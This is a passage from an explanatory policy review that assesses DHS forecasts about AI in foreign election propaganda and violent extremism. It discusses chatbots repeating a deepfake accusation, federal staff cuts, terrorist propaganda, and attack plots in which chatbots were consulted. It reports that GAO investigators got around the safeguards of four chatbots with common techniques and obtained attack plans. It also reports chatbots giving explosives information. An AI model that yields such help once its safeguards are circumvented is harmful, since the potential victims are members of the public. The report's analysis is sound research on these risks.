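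Almost a day after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation to people who asked about it. Google's AI search summary did too, citing pages that didn't mention the matter. DHS had described AI mostly as a way to make propaganda, but in this case AI also spread it. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's article and once directed the government's center on foreign influence, argued that chatbots help such claims reach a much broader audience than any social media meme could. Her claim goes beyond the evidence, because nobody has published how many people asked about the accusation.

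AI summaries of search results are probably a bigger risk than chatbots. Only 8 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, according to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome 2026). But about 60 percent report reading AI search summaries, according to ISD, a research group that studies online manipulation. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and the monitoring company NewsGuard found that the summaries did worse than the chatbots, though both rejected foreign falsehoods most of the time. The six chatbots that the Brennan Center tested also rejected every familiar conspiracy theory about US elections, even under pressure. The Talarico video was a harder test because the systems did not yet have any reliable reporting to draw on.

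Chatbots can also mislead voters without foreign involvement. Kevin Greene of Princeton found that most of the models he tested correctly answered questions about when, where and how to vote 92 to 95 percent of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out that election rules can differ from county to county and change between elections. A wrong answer about a deadline could prevent someone from voting.

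Americans also made many deepfakes. Months before the Russian video, a Republican political action committee had paid six figures for ads with a deepfake of Talarico singing in a dress, the Washington Examiner reported in *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). A foreign fake stands out less when domestic campaigns routinely use the same methods.

*After the Vote*, a review of social media by the monitoring company Open Measures, found that fraud rumors were common. Many grew out of real power cuts, machine errors or misread vote totals, and rumors of that kind don't require AI. They faded considerably after President Trump told The New York Times that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results, and they led to no disruptive protests. Trump later shared posts questioning the election's honesty, but Open Measures did not see those posts spread widely. Trump's statements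 seem to have affected the rumors more than the quality of forged videos did.

### Cuts to federal election-security work

The government went into the midterms with fewer people watching for foreign propaganda. The Brennan Center reported that ODNI cut more than 500 staff, roughly 30 percent of its workforce, between January and August 2025. ODNI then scaled back its Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Congress had created in 2022 to track covert foreign efforts to shape American opinion. The FBI closed its task force on foreign influence. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect their election systems, lost about a third of its staff, reportedly including more than a dozen people who monitored foreign disinformation. I&A was shrinking at the same time.

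The Brennan Center is a critic of the administration, which had its own reasons. Republicans who supported the change at ODNI argued that the ODNI center's work against foreign disinformation had suppressed conservatives' free speech, as The Record reported in *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to election threats*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a similar reason in April 2025 for closing the State Department's office on foreign disinformation. The concern is real because foreign propagandists often amplify things that Americans already believe, so an official who flags the propaganda may end up flagging Americans too. But this is a stronger argument for limiting what agencies ask social media companies to remove than for ending efforts to detect foreign operations and tell the public about them.

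ODNI moved the center's work to other offices and has since chosen officials to coordinate its response to election threats. State governments replaced some of the lost federal support. But *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said federal cooperation with states and industry was weakening ahead of the midterms. Norden told Hendrix that many election officials would now refuse federal help because they had lost trust in the administration and the people they used to work with were gone.

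The cuts also make DHS's forecasts harder to check. In 2024, intelligence officials held regular public briefings on foreign influence and issued alerts about deepfakes of Harris. In the Talarico case, the Council on Foreign Relations cites an attribution by Graphika and other independent researchers, who can trace accounts and compare videos but can't intercept a foreign official's orders to run a campaign. Company reports fill part of the gap, but they offer only what the Brennan Center's summary of Tisler (2026), *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, calls "a glimpse" of foreign tactics. If officials disclose fewer operations, fewer will appear in the public record, even in a year when foreign states run more of them.

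## AI in the hands of violent extremists: the forecasts and the record

In the 2025 edition, DHS expected foreign terrorist organizations and domestic violent extremists to use generative AI "to support their operations, messaging, and recruitment", as MeriTalk quoted it. Its warning about people getting around chatbots' safeguards also covered bomb-making instructions.

The forecast covers propaganda, recruitment and operations, which each need different evidence. Extremists publish their propaganda, so anyone can collect it. To show that AI helped a group recruit, a researcher has to find out why people joined. The evidence on operations comes mostly from police, who may find a suspect's chatbot history after an attack or an arrest. DHS predicted only that extremists would use AI for these activities, so a few real cases of each are enough to make the forecast correct.

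### Propaganda

The forecast about messaging was the safest, because extremists were already using AI for it. The Islamic State's Khorasan branch, based in Afghanistan, made deepfake news bulletins after the attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall in March 2024. It had reportedly run AI courses for its propaganda staff since 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Washington research center CSIS.

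The best-known count, from November 2023, also predates the forecast. Tech Against Terrorism, a group that helps online platforms find terrorist content, said it had archived more than 5,000 AI-generated items from extremist channels. The count shows that extremists had adopted the technology, but it doesn't measure what share of their propaganda was AI-generated or how many people saw it.

Later reports make stronger claims. The Middle East Media Research Institute, which monitors jihadist media, published a 117-page study in November 2025 arguing that AI had created a "new era of terrorism", as Swindle (2025) reported in *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created 'New Era of Terrorism,' Study Reveals*. European Union reports described the use of generative AI in extremist propaganda as unprecedented. But terrorist incidents in the EU fell from 120 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, according to European Commission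 figures cited in EconoTimes' *EU Reports Find Younger Terror Suspects, Unprecedented AI Propaganda Use* (2026). The fall shows that more AI propaganda need not bring more attacks within the same year, but many things affect the number of attacks, so the propaganda may still have had an effect.

There are reasons to expect a weak effect. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a May 2026 article in the journal CTC Sentinel, points out that everyone else can now produce endless content too, so extremists must compete harder for attention. AI can also damage a movement's credibility. Jihadist groups depend on recognized religious authorities, and their followers are unlikely to accept an algorithm as one. The article describes terrorists' use of AI in propaganda so far as "predominantly low-stakes, low-impact", a phrase from earlier research.

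AI translation may matter more to violent extremists than deepfakes. A small group that once needed translators to reach people in other countries can now use a chatbot. This saves effort, though most propaganda fails regardless of language.

### Recruitment

There is much less evidence on recruitment. The CTC Sentinel article found no studies showing that terrorists had used AI to aim propaganda at susceptible individuals, and none explaining how a chatbot could automate radicalization. People usually join extremist movements through friends, family or a recruiter they come to trust.

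Analysts often cite the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. He planned to kill Queen Elizabeth and had discussed the plan with Sarai, a chatbot he treated as his girlfriend. The case suggests that a chatbot can provide companionship to a dangerous person, but it happened almost a year before ChatGPT's release, and no extremist group was using Sarai to recruit him.

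That distinction affects how to score the forecast, because DHS wrote that extremists would use AI to support recruitment. A lonely person who grows more extreme while talking to an ordinary commercial chatbot may be as dangerous as a recruit, but nobody recruited that person. CSIS considers this reinforcement perhaps the most socially significant effect of AI on terrorism. It also cautions that most isolated people never become terrorists, and that a chatbot adds to grievances that already exist.

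The problem would be hard to catch with the usual safety tests, which check whether a chatbot refuses a single bad question. A user's views may shift over weeks without any one message looking alarming. ISD's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) therefore recommends testing longer, escalating conversations. It also recommends that companies do more than refuse requests and close accounts, since neither step helps the user.

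DHS's forecast about recruitment is plausible but unproven on the public evidence. It arguably came true if recruitment loosely includes using AI to write propaganda, but there is no good evidence that AI has brought extremist groups more members.

### Attacks in which someone consulted a chatbot

On January 1, 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, an active-duty Army soldier named Matthew Livelsberger, had shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven people. Las Vegas police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and the sheriff called it the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build such a device. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activity.

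The case supports the forecast less than it first appears to, because it is doubtful that Livelsberger fits DHS's definition of a domestic violent extremist. He left political writings, but the FBI said the explosion appeared to be a suicide by a veteran with post-traumatic stress disorder.

The bombing in Palm Springs, California, fits the forecasts better. On May 17, 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic, killing himself and injuring four other people. The FBI called it terrorism and described his views as nihilistic. According to a federal court filing, he had asked an AI chat program about making explosives. Prosecutors also accused another man of supplying him with bomb materials. The filing doesn't show how much the program's answers helped him, and general information about explosives was available long before chatbots.

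There are more cases outside the United States. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, counts at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. In late August 2026, for example, police in Montreal arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack, allegedly with AI's help. Indian investigators say that a man accused over the November 2025 bombing in Delhi learned about explosives from ChatGPT and YouTube, which suggests that the chatbot was one of several sources.

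These numbers will probably rise even if AI makes nobody more dangerous. People planning attacks used to look things up with search engines, and as they switch to chatbots, like other people, more plots will involve AI. A better measure would compare how often plots succeed with and without a chatbot, but eleven cases are too few for that. ABC News' *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary* (2026) reports that the FBI arrested at least 16 people in the United States in a year and a half for allegedly plotting or supporting attacks for al-Qaeda or ISIS, but it doesn't say how many of them had used AI.

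The strongest evidence that an organized group uses AI in its operations comes from Nigeria. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) describes interviews with former members of Boko Haram, a US-designated FTO, who told her that the group had begun using AI years earlier. According to ICCT's summary of the research, members used chatbots to improve their explosives and tactics, and jihadist organizations have given regional affiliates training and guidelines on AI. Former fighters may exaggerate, and interviews can't establish how many more people the group killed because it used AI. The interviews still support DHS's forecast that FTOs would use AI in operations, although the attacks were in West Africa, not the United States.

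The deadliest US attack of 2025 happened on the same day as the Las Vegas explosion. A man inspired by the Islamic State drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans, killing 14 people and injuring 57, according to ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026). Driving into a crowd takes little technical knowledge. DHS predicted in the 2024 edition that violent extremists would likely keep using "accessible, easy-to-use weapons", and that forecast fits the year's death toll better than the one about AI.

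### Chemical and biological weapons

The 2024 edition warned about AI and new chemical compounds, but it also said that deliberate use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons against the United States would "likely be limited". Both statements can be true, because AI could make such a weapon easier to design while most attackers still preferred guns.

The reassurance has held up, as no AI-assisted chemical or biological attack in the United States is publicly known. Former Boko Haram members said the group had once considered weapons capable of mass casualties, but its use of AI "remains conventional", according to Juelich, who is quoted in The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

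Concern has since moved toward biological weapons. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, discusses a New York Times report in which biosecurity experts tested public chatbots and received very detailed suggestions about dangerous pathogens. Alexe fears that chatbots could make it easier to turn the intention to attack into a feasible plan. CSIS accepts that AI could help people overcome particular obstacles but argues that they would still need materials, a laboratory and practical skill that is hard to learn from text. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in such weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never demonstrated a serious ability to use them.

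Most terrorist groups also have supporters they don't want to kill, and an epidemic would not spare those supporters. CSIS is more worried about cults and about people who hate society as a whole, whom the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", because they have no supporters to lose. The risk depends on a very small number of unusual people, so we can learn little about it from a few years without an attack.

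### A gradual change or a sudden one?

CSIS expects AI to lower barriers gradually. Terrorist groups tend to be cautious about technology because a failed experiment can expose them or waste scarce money, and guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80 percent of attacks over the past decade. Many plots also fail because the attacker panics, makes mistakes or can't manage the logistics. AI can't remove those problems, so CSIS predicts "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors". The CTC Sentinel article reaches a similar conclusion, but CSIS quotes it, so the two assessments are not entirely independent.

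Officials sounded more alarmed in autumn 2026. On September 10, a DHS spokesperson told reporters that terrorists were "increasingly experimenting with generative AI", in part to explore attacks with explosives and biological agents, and that AI could make terrorism faster and harder to detect. In October, a former head of DHS intelligence warned that AI could cut the time needed to plan an attack from years to hours, according to CBN News' *Former DHS Intelligence Chief Warns AI Could Shrink Attack Planning* (2026).

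A government test published the next month supports part of the second warning. For *Artificial Intelligence*, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, posed as malicious users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Each chatbot helped them plan a feasible attack in less than 12 hours, either a bombing meant to kill many people or an assault on the electrical grid. Every chatbot's safeguards reacted, in some cases by suspending an account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques.

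GAO also found that the information "wasn't new", but the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. The time saved matters a lot to someone who would otherwise give up, but much less to a determined attacker. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and expert interviews. These methods can show that a plan is sound, but not that a frightened amateur could carry it out.

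The two sides disagree more about what has held attackers back than about what AI can do. GAO's result is very worrying if the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, but faster planning changes less if, as CSIS believes, the obstacles were a lack of nerve, skill and materials and the risk of arrest. The US attacks of 2025 fit the CSIS view better. The two attackers who had consulted a chatbot killed only themselves, while the New Orleans attacker killed 14 people with a truck. But three attacks are a small sample, and chatbots have improved since then.

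AI agents could also change the answer. In a March 2026 letter asking GAO to review AI-enabled terrorism, the House Homeland Security Committee warned that agents could plan and adapt terrorist activity over time with little human oversight. Hackers already use agents this way. As far as investigators have said, the attackers in Las Vegas and Palm Springs only asked a chatbot questions.

### A bill to require yearly reviews

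The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act would require DHS and the Director of National Intelligence to publish an annual assessment of how terrorists use generative AI, for five years. Each assessment would have to include a review of the previous year's incidents, which the HTA is not required to include. Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in February 2025, and the House passed it that November.

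The bill may miss some of the most useful cases. According to congress.wiki, the reviews would cover AI used to spread violent extremist messaging or to try to enhance chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. An attacker who asks a chatbot about an ordinary bomb, as Bartkus did, might fall outside both categories. The bill also provides no new money, although I&A has shrunk.

As of May 2026, congress.wiki listed no action on the bill after November 20, 2025. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

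### Violence against AI companies

DHS's forecasts described extremists using AI, but not people attacking others because of it. In April 2026, an attacker targeted the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Days earlier, someone had fired 13 bullets at the home of an Indianapolis councilor who had supported a data center, and investigators reportedly found a note there reading "No Data Centers". The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cautions that two incidents do not amount to a movement and that the courts had yet to rule on the allegations in either case.

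Anti-technology violence predates chatbots. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", killed three people between 1978 and 1996. According to ICCT, the Vulkangruppe has carried out at least 13 attacks on technology infrastructure in Germany since 2011, including one in 2024 that stopped production at a Tesla factory for several days. On April 3, 2026, Italian police arrested a man in Rome who was allegedly preparing attacks inspired by Kaczynski.

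AI has given this hostility new targets and perhaps more supporters. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, found that direct threats against people promoting AI had risen, and that the most common online threat was to sabotage data centers. Online threats don't reliably predict how many attacks will follow, because most people who make them never act. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) instead examines the violence so far and how earlier terrorist causes emerged.

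DHS may have missed this because it was looking for ways adversaries might misuse a new tool. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage argues that terrorism researchers overlooked it too, in a report summarized in Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and the Structural Drivers of Political Violence* (2026). AI can also create grievances by putting people out of work or leaving them isolated, and chatbot safeguards would not prevent that.

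Federal agencies have since taken up the subject. WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports on "anti-tech extremism" from DHS, the FBI and fusion centers (state and local offices that share threat information with federal agencies). MLXIO, summarizing the documents, asks whether the agencies can separate violent people from lawful protesters, angry workers and critics of surveillance. Many people oppose data centers because of noise, water use or electricity bills, and they may use the same slogans as someone who shoots at a councilor's house.

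The earlier criticism of I&A over its treatment of protesters makes the objection hard to dismiss. Surveillance could also be counterproductive. Researchers cited in AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change* (2026) warned that monitoring peaceful protesters and silencing reasonable calls for regulation could push more people toward violence. Lubrano, a researcher quoted in the same article, said the authorities were "not off to a great start", though they could still avoid repeating the mistakes they had made with other forms of extremism.

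The shootings and threats justify police attention. But DHS's own definition of a DVE depends on violence, so an opinion about technology isn't enough to meet it. Investigators who follow that definition can pursue someone who threatens an AI executive without opening files on people just for attending a zoning meeting. The public can't tell whether the agencies are following it, because the reports remain unpublished.
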